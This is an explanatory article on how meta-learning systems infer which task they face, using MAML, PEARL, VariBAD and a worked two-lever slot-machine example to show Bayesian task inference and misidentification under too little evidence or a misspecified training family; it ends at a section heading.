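# Task identification and adaptation in meta-learning systems, and what happens when the task is misidentified

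## Learning across tasks, and what it means to mistake the task

Meta-learning, also called "learning to learn", trains machine-learning systems on many related tasks so that they can adapt to a new one from a small amount of data. Ordinary machine learning trains a system for a single task. A network that has learned to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs usually cannot tell cats from horses, and teaching it to do so requires collecting more pictures and training again. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) point out in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the two tasks have much in common, since both require finding the animal in the picture and recognising the shape of an ear or a nose. A system trained on many such distinctions can learn the next one from a handful of examples.

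Before the system can use its training, it has to work out which task it faces, usually without being told. If it identifies the wrong task, it may carry out that task very competently instead of the one it was given.

A *task* is one problem with its own data or its own rule for giving rewards. The *training family* is the set of tasks engineers trained the system on, along with how often each appeared. These tasks share some structure and differ in the rest. The *context* is the data from the current situation that the system uses to identify its task, and *adaptation* is the change in behaviour that follows from the context.

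Meta-learning has two phases, meta-training and use. In meta-training, a program draws a task from the training family, lets the system adapt to it on a little data, measures how well the adapted system performs, and then adjusts the system's weights (the numerical parameters of its network) so that adaptation goes better next time. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this as a nested loop, with an inner loop that adapts to one task and an outer loop that improves how the system adapts. In use, only the inner loop runs. Some designs adapt by changing the weights in a few quick training steps, while others change only the contents of a memory. When a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights, researchers call this *in-context learning*. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), the term first described an ability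 of large language models trained on vast amounts of data.

### Twenty-five pictures and a running robot

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, tested their method on MiniImagenet, a collection of photographs, with 64 classes of object for training and 24 others for the final test. In each test task, the model receives a context of 25 labelled pictures, five from each of five classes it has never seen, and must label new pictures from the same classes. It labelled about 63% of the new pictures correctly, and about 49% when given only one example per class. Guessing would get 20%. The context in these tasks is supplied in advance, and its labels show fairly directly what the task is.

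Adapting is harder for a robot, because it must collect its own context. Finn and colleagues also trained a simulated cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, to run at a goal speed that differs from task to task. The program picks the speed at random between 0 and 2 and never shows it to the robot. The reward at each step is minus the gap between the robot's current speed and the goal. If the robot runs at 1.0 and gets −0.4, the goal must be 0.6 or 1.4. It can find out which by speeding up to 1.2, where the reward will be −0.2 if the goal is 1.4 and −0.6 if it is 0.6. A trained network need not do this arithmetic explicitly, but to run at the right speed it has to behave roughly as though it had. Nine years later, *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) still uses the problem, with the same range of speeds, in episodes of 100 steps.

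The cheetah is a case of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. Those actions determine what evidence the agent sees, so a cheetah that never changes its speed cannot tell 0.6 from 1.4. Some agents learn from recordings instead, and researchers call the policy that produced the recording the *behaviour policy*. This policy affects the data, and *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system may rely on correlations that hold in the recordings but fail on new tasks.

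How much running is enough to identify the task depends on the system as well as the task. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its system may need a sufficient stretch of history before it identifies the current task accurately. The robot wouldn't have to identify the task if someone gave it the goal speed. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) use this difference to distinguish meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent has to identify its task from data, from the easier problem of multi-task reinforcement learning, where it receives a true description of the task.

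### What the training rewards

Most versions of meta-training aim at something like the following:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{C,\,D \,\sim\, T}\;\big[\,L_T\big(f_\theta(C),\, D\big)\,\big]$$

The symbols stand for these things:

- $\theta$ is the set of weights that meta-training adjusts.
- $p(T)$ is the training family, and $T \sim p(T)$ means drawing a task $T$ from it, common tasks more often than rare ones.
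- $C$ is the context, a little data from task $T$.
- $D$ is new data from the same task, which the system did not have when it adapted.
- $f_\theta(C)$ is the adapted system: the predictor or policy that results once a system with weights $\theta$ has taken in the context.
- $L_T$ is the loss, a number that is large when the adapted system does badly at task $T$. In reinforcement learning it is minus the total reward.
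- $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average of", and $\min_\theta$ means "choose the weights that make this as small as possible".

The system is given some data $C$ from a task and tested on other data $D$ from the same task, and the result is averaged over the training family. In the picture example, $C$ is the 25 labelled photographs and $D$ is the new ones.

Reinforcement learning complicates this a little, since both $C$ and $D$ depend on what the agent does. The designer also has to decide whether rewards count while the agent is still learning about its task. Beck and colleagues explain that an initial trial period in which rewards don't count favours agents that take more risks in exploring. If rewards count at every step, the agent has to collect them while it is still learning about the task.

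The task $T$ determines the loss, but $f_\theta$ receives only the context $C$. A system can therefore score well across a varied family of tasks only by using what $C$ reveals about $T$, so it can learn to identify tasks without being explicitly programmed to. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this point about networks with memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Because the training procedure hides the task's identity, the network must use its past experience to lower its loss.

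The average also runs only over $p(T)$, so doing terribly on a task outside the training family does not count against the weights. Beck and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which meta-learning gives fast adaptation in use but requires a great deal of data in training and loses some generality. The cheetah can home in on its goal quickly partly because it never had to allow for a goal of 5 in training.

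### Before and after the evidence

In statistical terms, the *prior* is the set of probabilities the system gives to the tasks before seeing the context, and the *posterior* is the set it gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule determines how the context changes the prior into the posterior. In meta-learning, the prior comes from the training family. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) call the training distribution "the prior" in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. If one task made up nine tenths of the training, a well-trained system starts by giving that task a high probability.

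Beck and colleagues note that for an ideal agent the posterior is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that the agent could discard the record of what happened, keep only the current state of its surroundings and the probabilities of the tasks, and choose just as well. Most real systems hold something rougher. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned belief or "embedding", a list of numbers that summarizes the current task. Other systems represent the task only in the state of a memory that also stores other things. The term *task estimate* covers whatever a system holds about the current task, whether that is a probability distribution, a vector or a memory state.

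A posterior is only as good as the list of tasks it covers and the data that went into it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the tasks or data met in training and those met in use. Ortega and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the true source of the data is one of the hypotheses under consideration, which may not hold in practice. When it doesn't, according to *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026), the policy can have trouble telling tasks apart, and the system forms spurious links between data and tasks.

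### A machine with two levers

A much smaller example makes it possible to follow all of this in numbers. A slot machine has two levers, and each pull pays either one coin or nothing. There are two tasks:

| | Lever 1 pays with probability | Lever 2 pays with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Task L | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Task R | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The engineers trained the system on L and R equally often, and no machine changed from one kind to the other during training. Nothing on the outside of the machine shows which kind it is.

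The training family is half L and half R, so the prior probability of L is 0.5. The context is the record of pulls and payouts so far. The task estimate needs only the current probability of L, since R has the remaining probability. The policy is the rule for choosing a lever given that estimate. Once the system has finished exploring, the sensible rule is to pull the lever that pays better in the more likely task.

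A player with no evidence about the task earns an average of 0.5 coins per pull from either lever. A player who knows the task earns 0.8, while one who is sure of the wrong task earns 0.2, much less than they would by choosing levers at random.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on machines like this one, in which the two probabilities always add up to one. Their easy version used 0.1 and 0.9 and their medium version used 0.25 and 0.75, so the machine here falls in between. Because the probabilities are linked, a pull on either lever gives evidence about both. Standard methods for slot-machine problems treat the levers as unrelated and ignore that link, but a system trained only on machines of this kind can learn to use it.

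### The wrong task or the wrong skill

*Task misidentification* occurs when a system's estimate of its task favours the wrong one. It is easy to confuse with a lack of skill because both lead to poor results.

Suppose the machine is of type L. One system strongly favours R and pulls lever 2 every time. It earns 0.2 coins per pull, although its policy would be perfect on an R machine. Another system is correctly almost certain of L but has a poor policy, and pulls lever 1 only two times in three. It earns 0.6 coins per pull. More training in how to play would help the second system but not the first. A system whose estimate is still 0.5 has made neither error, since not yet knowing the task is different from being wrong about it. Luck makes these cases harder to tell apart, because even the right lever fails to pay one time in five.

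Researchers often separate the two kinds of failure with an *oracle*, a comparison system that receives the identity of the task as an extra input. Finn and colleagues used one for the cheetah, a policy that received the goal speed as an input. The oracle's remaining errors cannot come from not knowing the task, so the gap between it and the ordinary system roughly measures how much not knowing the task hurts performance. The measure is rough because it combines misidentification with uncertainty justified by limited evidence, and because the two systems may also differ in skill. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a similar split for models that predict from examples in their input. Part of their error comes from not yet knowing which kind of task they face and shrinks as examples accumulate, while the rest comes from the task itself.

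The same separation is possible on paper. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives imperfect task inference its own term in a bound on an agent's total error. The term is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ measure how much worse the task estimate is than the true task label at predicting the next reward and the next state of the world, respectively. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the bound multiplies $\epsilon_R$ by 100 and $\epsilon_P$ by 9,900 times the largest reward. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be far smaller, but it shows why a slight error about the task can matter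 a lot for an agent that plans far ahead.

An experiment by Najar and colleagues suggests that the two abilities can be separated in practice too. They switched off the part of their agent that updates its memory within an episode. Performance fell sharply in a maze where the only reward was at a hidden goal, but changed little on a set of robot-arm tasks where the agent could see its goal and the kind of task was easy to recognise.

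### Four sources of misidentification

The training objective assumes that the context is long enough to be informative, that the task comes from $p(T)$, that the context was generated in the same way as in training, and that $C$ and $D$ belong to the same task. Each assumption can fail in use, and each failure leads to a wrong estimate in a different way.

1. Too little evidence: the context is too short or too noisy to single out the task, so that one unlucky pull of lever 1 on an L machine points to R. More data of the same kind reliably cures only this one.
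2. A true task outside the training family: on a machine whose levers pay equally well, a system that has met only L and R has no correct answer available.
3. Evidence that misleads: a long run of pulls on lever 1 looks like a sign that lever 1 pays, when it only reflects the habits of whoever was pulling.
4. Evidence that is out of date: someone swaps the L machine for an R machine overnight, and most of the context still comes from the day before.

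## How a trained system works out which task it faces

On the two-lever machine, Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate of the task. The calculation is easiest with *odds*, the probability of L divided by the probability of R. The training family has as many L machines as R machines, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each pull multiplies the odds by the chance of that result on an L machine divided by its chance on an R machine. For lever 1, this multiplier is 0.8/0.2, or 4, when the lever pays and 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, when it doesn't.

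Three payouts in a row on lever 1 give odds of 64 to 1:

| Payouts so far | Odds of L | Probability of L | Chance that lever 1 pays next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 0.79 |

The last column gives the average of the two possible payout rates, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the current probabilities of L and R. Statisticians call this average the *posterior predictive* probability.

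A payout on lever 2 divides the odds by 4, and a miss multiplies them by 4. The order of the pulls doesn't matter. A player needs to remember only one number, the count of results pointing to L minus the count pointing to R. If that number is $n$, the odds are $4^n$.

The prior matters too. If only one training machine in ten had been an L, the odds would have started at 1 to 9, and three payouts would have raised them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%.

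### How practice at prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues show how a network with a memory can learn this arithmetic just by practising prediction on many tasks. For the slot machine, the training would go like this:

1. The training program picks an L or an R machine at random and doesn't tell the network which.
2. Before each pull, the network predicts the probability of a payout.
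3. After the pull, the program computes the *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually happened. A confident wrong prediction costs a lot.
4. The network takes the result into its memory and predicts the next pull. At the end of the sequence, the program adds up the losses, adjusts the weights to reduce them, clears the memory and picks another machine.

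If there are 1,000 training machines, 500 of each kind, and the first two pulls on each are both on lever 1, the first pull pays on about 400 of the L machines and 100 of the R machines. The network has received the same input on all 500 of these, so it has to make the same prediction for all of them. The second pull then pays on 320 of those L machines and 20 of those R machines, which is 340 out of 500, or 68%. Log-loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, so training pushes the network's prediction towards 0.68, the figure in the table.

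The network never had to apply Bayes' rule to get there. Among machines that paid on the first pull, L machines really are four times as common as R machines, and the network only had to match the frequencies in front of it. In general, the prediction that minimises the average loss is

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_T P(T \mid x_{<t})\; P(x_t \mid T, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$, $P(T \mid x_{<t})$ is the posterior probability of task $T$, and $P(x_t \mid T, x_{<t})$ is the prediction of someone who knew that the task was $T$. The costly part of the calculation happens during training, and in use only the memory changes.

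For this to work, the memory has to keep all the information the history contains about the task. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to take any value. The ideal prediction for heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), so only the two counts matter, and heads then tails leaves the ideal predictor in the same state as tails then heads. A diagram of these states forms a grid. The researchers trained a network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses, and a two-dimensional plot of its memory states looked very much like that grid.

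They also use a standard bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task. The ideal predictor's total extra log-loss in bits, compared with a predictor that knows the task, is at most $-\log_2 P(T)$, where $P(T)$ is the task's share of the training family. This holds however long the sequence is. The bound is one bit for the slot machine and about ten bits for a task that made up a thousandth of the training family, so it allows more extra loss on a rare task before the system predicts it well.

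All of this describes the best possible predictor. A real network gets close only if it has enough memory, some setting of its weights can represent the ideal solution, and training finds that setting. Ortega and colleagues add that its behaviour in situations that never arose in training, including longer sequences, depends on how well it generalises.

### Comparing trained networks with the ideal

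Researchers can check whether real networks behave like a perfect Bayesian agent on problems simple enough to solve exactly. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a biased coin, and four slot-machine tasks with two levers. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks had an LSTM, a common kind of memory layer. For each task, the researchers could calculate what a perfect Bayesian agent would do.

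For prediction problems, they measured the gap in behaviour by adding up the *KL divergence* between the network's forecast and the ideal one at every step. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For slot machines, several policies can be equally good, so they compared rewards instead. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost impossible to tell apart from the ideal agents. In the examples they plotted, the match held for 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 20.

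Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether each agent could *simulate* the other. They treated both agents as machines whose internal state changes with every input. One machine simulates another if a translation between their states keeps the two in step and produces the same outputs. The researchers fed both agents the same histories and trained a small separate network to translate between their states.

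Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's states hardly changed the outputs, but translating in the other direction sometimes changed them noticeably. This is probably because the networks store more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal agent in the same state, but may put the network in two different states. Both network states can then be translated into the agent's single state, but that state can't be translated back into both.

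Some of the internal evidence is weaker than it looks because untrained networks gave similar results. After training, two to four dimensions captured 88–97% of the variation in memory states made up of 64 or 512 numbers. The same number of dimensions captured 93–98% in untrained networks, so this result doesn't show that the networks learned a compact summary. The translated states were also often no more accurate after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own place in memory, which would mean the information is there before any learning. The outputs are better evidence, because training did bring them into line with the ideal.

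They also replaced the memory with a fixed window of the most recent steps. Short windows badly hurt performance. Longer windows restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others the improvement levelled off.

The researchers chose these small problems because the right answer was known. Mikulik and colleagues caution that on harder problems the network may be unable to implement the ideal solution, or training may not find it. Their result makes Bayes' rule a good first model of a well-trained system on tasks from its training family, but a less certain one on larger problems.

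### Where the task estimate sits

The simplest design for an agent keeps everything in one recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at each step. The network takes in observations, actions and rewards, and uses its activations to choose the next action. Its estimate of the task is mixed into those activations with everything else it tracks, so there is no separate task variable for an engineer to inspect. *RL²* (2016) uses this design and is named for a "fast" reinforcement-learning algorithm learned by a "slow" one. The slow algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning, which sets the network's weights during training. *RL²* reports results comparable to those of theoretically optimal algorithms on small problems, but found that the slow outer training was a bottleneck.

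A separate *encoder* makes the estimate easier to find. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, a design that Hoppmann and Scholz describe as a landmark and a frequent benchmark. Its encoder takes in individual *transitions*, each made up of a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. For each transition it produces a bell curve over a short vector $z$ that stands for the task, and it multiplies these curves together to get the posterior. The policy chooses an action based on the current state and a value of $z$ drawn from that posterior. While PEARL adapts, only the estimate of $z$ changes.

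Multiplying the curves plays the same role as multiplying the odds on the slot machine, and the order of the evidence again makes no difference. But a payout followed by a miss returns the slot machine's odds to even, whereas every extra transition narrows the product of the bell curves, even when the transitions disagree. If two transitions give curves of equal width centred on 1 and 3, the product is centred on 2 and has half the variance of either. The system may therefore misidentify the task with high confidence, settling on a point between two tasks that describes neither of them.

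PEARL trains its encoder with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The *critic* is a network that estimates how much reward a state and action will eventually lead to, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}$ is its error. The second term is a KL penalty for moving the posterior $q(z \mid C)$ away from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a single coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

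Together, the two terms train the encoder to produce a narrow estimate only when doing so improves the critic's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Rakelly and colleagues say this limits $z$ to what the agent needs for the task and reduces overfitting to the training tasks. It also means that $z$ captures only the differences between tasks that affect rewards, so two tasks for which the critic should predict the same values may get the same estimate.

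PEARL's policy and critic can learn from all the data the system has stored, while its encoder gets contexts from recently collected data, which is more like the data it will receive in use. Rakelly and colleagues report that this let PEARL learn from 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, also use an encoder, but train it to predict the environment instead of the value of actions. A recurrent network reads the history and produces a mean and a spread for a task vector. A second network, the *decoder*, uses that vector to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Because the decoder must predict the future, the encoder has to learn what the history implies about places the agent has not visited. VariBAD also has a KL penalty, but it measures the distance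 from the previous step's posterior, so each estimate starts from the one before, as in Bayes' rule. The system uses the decoder only during training. The policy receives both the mean and the spread, so it can behave differently when the estimate is uncertain.

In MAML, the method behind the photograph and cheetah experiments of Finn and colleagues, there is no separate task vector and no memory. The context goes in as training data, and the system takes one or a few gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights that reduce its error on the context. *Alpha MAML* (2019) writes out the procedure, which in the notation used so far is

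$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta, C), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(f_{\theta'}, D)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta'$ are the adapted weights. Meta-training looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a step on the context $C$ gives good results on new data $D$. The task estimate is the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and it steers behaviour directly because those weights are the predictor or the policy. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes the starting point as the model's inductive bias, its built-in assumptions about what the tasks have in common.

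A one-number model of lever 1 shows how close this comes to Bayes' rule. The model stores its predicted payout rate, which starts at 0.5, and takes one gradient step on the squared error after each pull. With a step size of 0.18, a single payout moves the prediction to 0.68, which is exactly the Bayesian answer. A second payout moves it to 0.80 and a third to 0.87, although no machine in the training family pays more than 0.8. Each gradient step moves the prediction towards the latest outcome, and nothing in such a simple model keeps it within the range of possible tasks. A large network has many more weights in which meta-training can store knowledge of that range. But Ortega and colleagues point out that the inference in MAML is built in and limited to a few steps, whereas a network with memory can learn its own way of updating.

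A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads the examples and the new question as one sequence. Its *attention* layers combine information from different positions, with weights that depend on the content. The task estimate sits in the activations it computes along the way, and the answer to the question depends on them. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* studies a simplified version with an explicit formula:

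$$M(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}) \;=\; \rho\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi(x_i, y_i),\; x_{k+1}\Big)$$

One part of the network, $\phi$, turns each example into a list of features. The model averages these lists to estimate the task, and another part, $\rho$, uses the average to answer the new question $x_{k+1}$. As with PEARL's encoder, the order of the examples doesn't affect the estimate. The number of examples may not affect it either. On the slot machine, three payouts out of three would produce the same average as thirty out of thirty, although the second result supports much more confidence.

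### Acting on one guess or on the whole posterior

PEARL uses its posterior to choose actions through *posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling. It draws one possible task from the posterior, acts for a whole episode as if that were the real task, then updates the posterior and draws again. Keeping the same guess for an episode lets the agent act on it long enough to find out whether it was right. Ortega and colleagues note that an agent that redraws at every step can become unstable, because it keeps switching between policies.

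A *Bayes-optimal* agent instead picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the whole posterior, taking into account what it will learn from each action. Suppose lever 1 has just paid, so L has a probability of 80%. The sampler chooses lever 1 four times out of five and lever 2 otherwise, and earns 0.61 coins on average on the next pull. The Bayes-optimal player always chooses lever 1 and earns 0.68 on average. Pulling lever 2 gives the sampler no extra information to make up for the lower reward, because on this machine both levers reveal the same amount about the task.

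In another version of the game, every machine also has a third lever, which pays half the time and lights a lamp showing whether the machine is L or R. With two pulls left and no evidence yet, the Bayes-optimal player pulls lever 3 first. That pull earns 0.5 coins on average, the same as either other lever, and the next earns 0.8 on average because the player now knows the task. The total is 1.3 coins, compared with 1.18 for the best player who ignores the lamp and 1.11 for the sampler. The sampler never pulls lever 3, however many pulls remain, because it pulls the best lever for the task it draws, which is lever 1 for L and lever 2 for R.

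Only the Bayes-optimal agent values information, and only to the extent that the information leads to more reward in the time remaining. When it has one pull left, information from that pull is worthless to it because there are no later pulls in which to use it.

Zintgraf and colleagues show the same difference in a grid where the agent must find a hidden goal, over six episodes of 15 steps each. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares in an efficient order, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent given the goal's location at the start. A posterior sampler picks one possible square, goes straight there, and if it finds nothing picks another, often crossing squares it has already checked. It needed six episodes to match the agent given the location. VariBAD, whose policy takes the whole posterior as input, matched that agent from the third episode.

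Posterior sampling remains popular because Bayes-optimal planning requires so much computation. Zintgraf and colleagues call exact Bayes-optimal planning intractable for all but the smallest problems, and their method, VariBAD, learns only an approximation. Ortega and colleagues describe a simple way to train a sampler when experts who know the task are available. The network learns to predict what the expert would do, and because it isn't told the task, its predictions mix the experts' choices in proportion to the posterior probability of each task. Learning a Bayes-optimal policy is much harder because the agent has to work out for itself how useful each piece of information will be later.

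If a sampler with a sound posterior draws R on an L machine, it will spend an episode acting as if the machine were R. That isn't misidentification in the sense used here, because its estimate may still favour L. One episode of behaviour would not be enough to distinguish an unlucky draw from a misidentified task.

### Error from training and error from too little context

Even a perfect system will sometimes be wrong about the task, so it helps to separate the mistakes that better training could prevent from those it couldn't. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki do this for models that predict a number from examples in their input. When squared error measures performance, the total splits exactly into two parts:

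$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M - f)^2\big] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid C)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's prediction, $f$ is the true value, and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the prediction of an ideal Bayesian predictor given the same context $C$. The *Bayes gap* measures how far the model is from the ideal. The *posterior variance* measures the uncertainty that remains in the ideal prediction, and it is the same for every model. Wakayama and Suzuki call it irreducible because training cannot remove it, although more context reduces it on average.

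In the slot machine example, the model predicts $f$, the true payout rate of lever 1. After one payout, the ideal prediction is 0.68 and the posterior variance is 0.058. A model that predicts 0.9 instead adds a Bayes gap of $(0.9 - 0.68)^2$, or 0.048, which nearly doubles the expected squared error, from 0.058 to 0.106. After three payouts in a row, the posterior variance falls to 0.005.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, for the simplified transformer, the Bayes gap shrinks with more training prompts and with longer ones. A shift in the inputs between training and use can widen the gap. In their experiments with an ordinary transformer, a formula combining the number and length of the prompts explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas using only one of the two explained 3% or less.

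Their second theorem concerns a training family that contains several *kinds* of task. If each new example counts on average against every wrong kind, the extra error from not knowing the kind is at most

$$5B^2\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-Dk/2} \;+\; (m-1)\,e^{-Ck}\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the number of kinds, $p$ is how common the true kind was in training, and $B$ is a limit on the size of the true values. $D$ is the average evidence per example against the closest wrong kind, and $C$ is a positive constant that also depends on how erratic the evidence is. Both terms shrink exponentially as examples arrive, which is why a few can be enough. A rare kind starts further behind, as the factor $(1-p)/p$ shows.

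On the slot machine, $D$ would be $0.6 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.83, because on an L machine 80% of the results multiply the odds of L by 4 and the other 20% divide them by 4. The odds therefore typically grow by a factor of about 2.3 per pull. If the examples give no evidence about which kind of task it is, as is roughly the case for the cheetah that never changes its speed, $D$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

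Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on a 12-layer transformer trained on 12.8 million prompts. Half of the tasks used a linear rule with five inputs, and half used a rule that first transformed each input nonlinearly. They compared the model with an ideal predictor that had to infer the kind of task and with an oracle that already knew it. The model closely matched the ideal predictor, and after three or four examples both were almost as accurate as the oracle. However, the two kinds of task were fairly easy to tell apart, because the coefficients centred on 3 for linear tasks and −3 for nonlinear ones, so the outputs tended to move in opposite directions.

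A harder test had three kinds of task and varying amounts of noise. After one example at the lowest noise level, the inferring predictor had an error of 18.0 and the oracle 4.1, so more than three quarters of the ideal predictor's error came from not knowing the kind. The model's own error was 19.2. Later in the context, the picture was this:

| Noise | Probability left on wrong kinds after 3 examples | After 5 examples | Model's error after 5 | Inferring predictor's error after 5 | Oracle's error after 5 |
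|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.10% | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 0.25% | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 9.3% | 0.54% | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

More noise slowed identification, as expected. In the top row, only a tenth of a percent of the probability remained on the wrong kinds after five examples, yet the inferring predictor's error was still about eight times the oracle's. Predictions for the wrong kind can be so far off that even a very small probability on that kind dominates the average error. In the bottom row, the three errors are close because most of the remaining error comes from noise that no predictor could remove.

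In these terms, too little evidence means a large posterior variance, and it can mislead even a system whose Bayes gap is zero. On an L machine, the first pull of lever 1 fails one time in five. An ideal player then gives R a probability of 80% and switches to lever 2. It has misidentified the task without making a reasoning error, and more training would not have helped. The ideal player favours the wrong task about 10% of the time after three pulls, 6% after five, and 2% after nine. It can also be very confident in the wrong task. On about one L machine in 125, lever 1 misses three times in a row, which leaves the player 98.5% sure of R. It then takes another five pulls on average to return to even odds.

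## When the true task lies outside the training family

On an L machine, a system recovers from misleading early results, because further pulls push the odds back towards L. More pulls don't help when the machine is neither an L nor an R. Suppose a new machine pays 60% of the time on lever 1 and 90% of the time on lever 2. A system trained only on L and R machines must identify it as one or the other, and both answers are wrong. The system still becomes certain of one of them, rather than keeping its estimate near 50%, which would suggest that neither fits.

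Say the system begins with lever 1. A payout still multiplies the odds of L by 4, and a miss still divides them by 4. The new machine pays six times in ten on that lever, so the logarithm of the odds changes on average by

$$0.6\ln 4 \;-\; 0.4\ln 4 \;=\; 0.2\ln 4 \;\approx\; 0.277$$

per pull. A typical record after 50 pulls is 30 payouts and 20 misses, which puts the odds of L at $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A player who believes in L also keeps pulling lever 1, and so may stay on the worse lever.

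### The nearest wrong task

The estimate moves towards whichever task is closest to the truth in *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the measure that Mikulik and colleagues used to compare forecasts. For a task $T$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, P_T) \;=\; \sum_x P^*(x)\,\ln\frac{P^*(x)}{P_T(x)}$$

where $P^*(x)$ is the true probability of outcome $x$ and $P_T(x)$ is its probability under task $T$. This is the extra log-loss per observation, on average, from predicting with $T$ instead of the truth. For the new machine, the divergences depend on the lever:

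| Lever pulled | Divergence from L | Divergence from R | Average change in log-odds of L per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 (pays 0.6) | 0.105 | 0.382 | +0.277 |
| Lever 2 (pays 0.9) | 1.146 | 0.037 | −1.109 |

The last column is the divergence from R minus the divergence from L. A system that pulls only lever 1 ends up certain of L, and one that pulls only lever 2 ends up certain of R. A system that pulls both levers drifts towards L only when more than 80% of its pulls are on lever 1. So which task is "nearest" depends partly on the system's choices.

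Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a general result that goes back to work from 1966. If a family doesn't contain the truth, then under certain regularity conditions the posterior concentrates around the family's KL-closest member as data accumulate. Its width no longer measures the real uncertainty, and a 95% interval may not contain even the closest member 95% of the time.

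The closest task in this sense is the one that best predicts the data, which may not be the best one for earning rewards. On lever 1, L predicts the payouts better than R does, but a player who believed the task was R would pull lever 2 and earn 0.9 coins per pull instead of 0.6. The logarithm also gives great weight to events that a task treats as nearly impossible. Jewson notes that a single outlier or a small change in the tails of the model can change which member is closest. If some task in the family had a lever that never paid, one payout from that lever would rule the task out for good, even if the real lever paid only once in a thousand pulls.

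The player can become confident even when L and R are equally far from the truth. If both levers pay half the time, the log-odds have no drift, but each pull still moves them up or down by $\ln 4$. After 100 pulls, the player has about a three in four chance of being more than 99% sure of one task or the other.

### A wrong prior that leaves room for the truth

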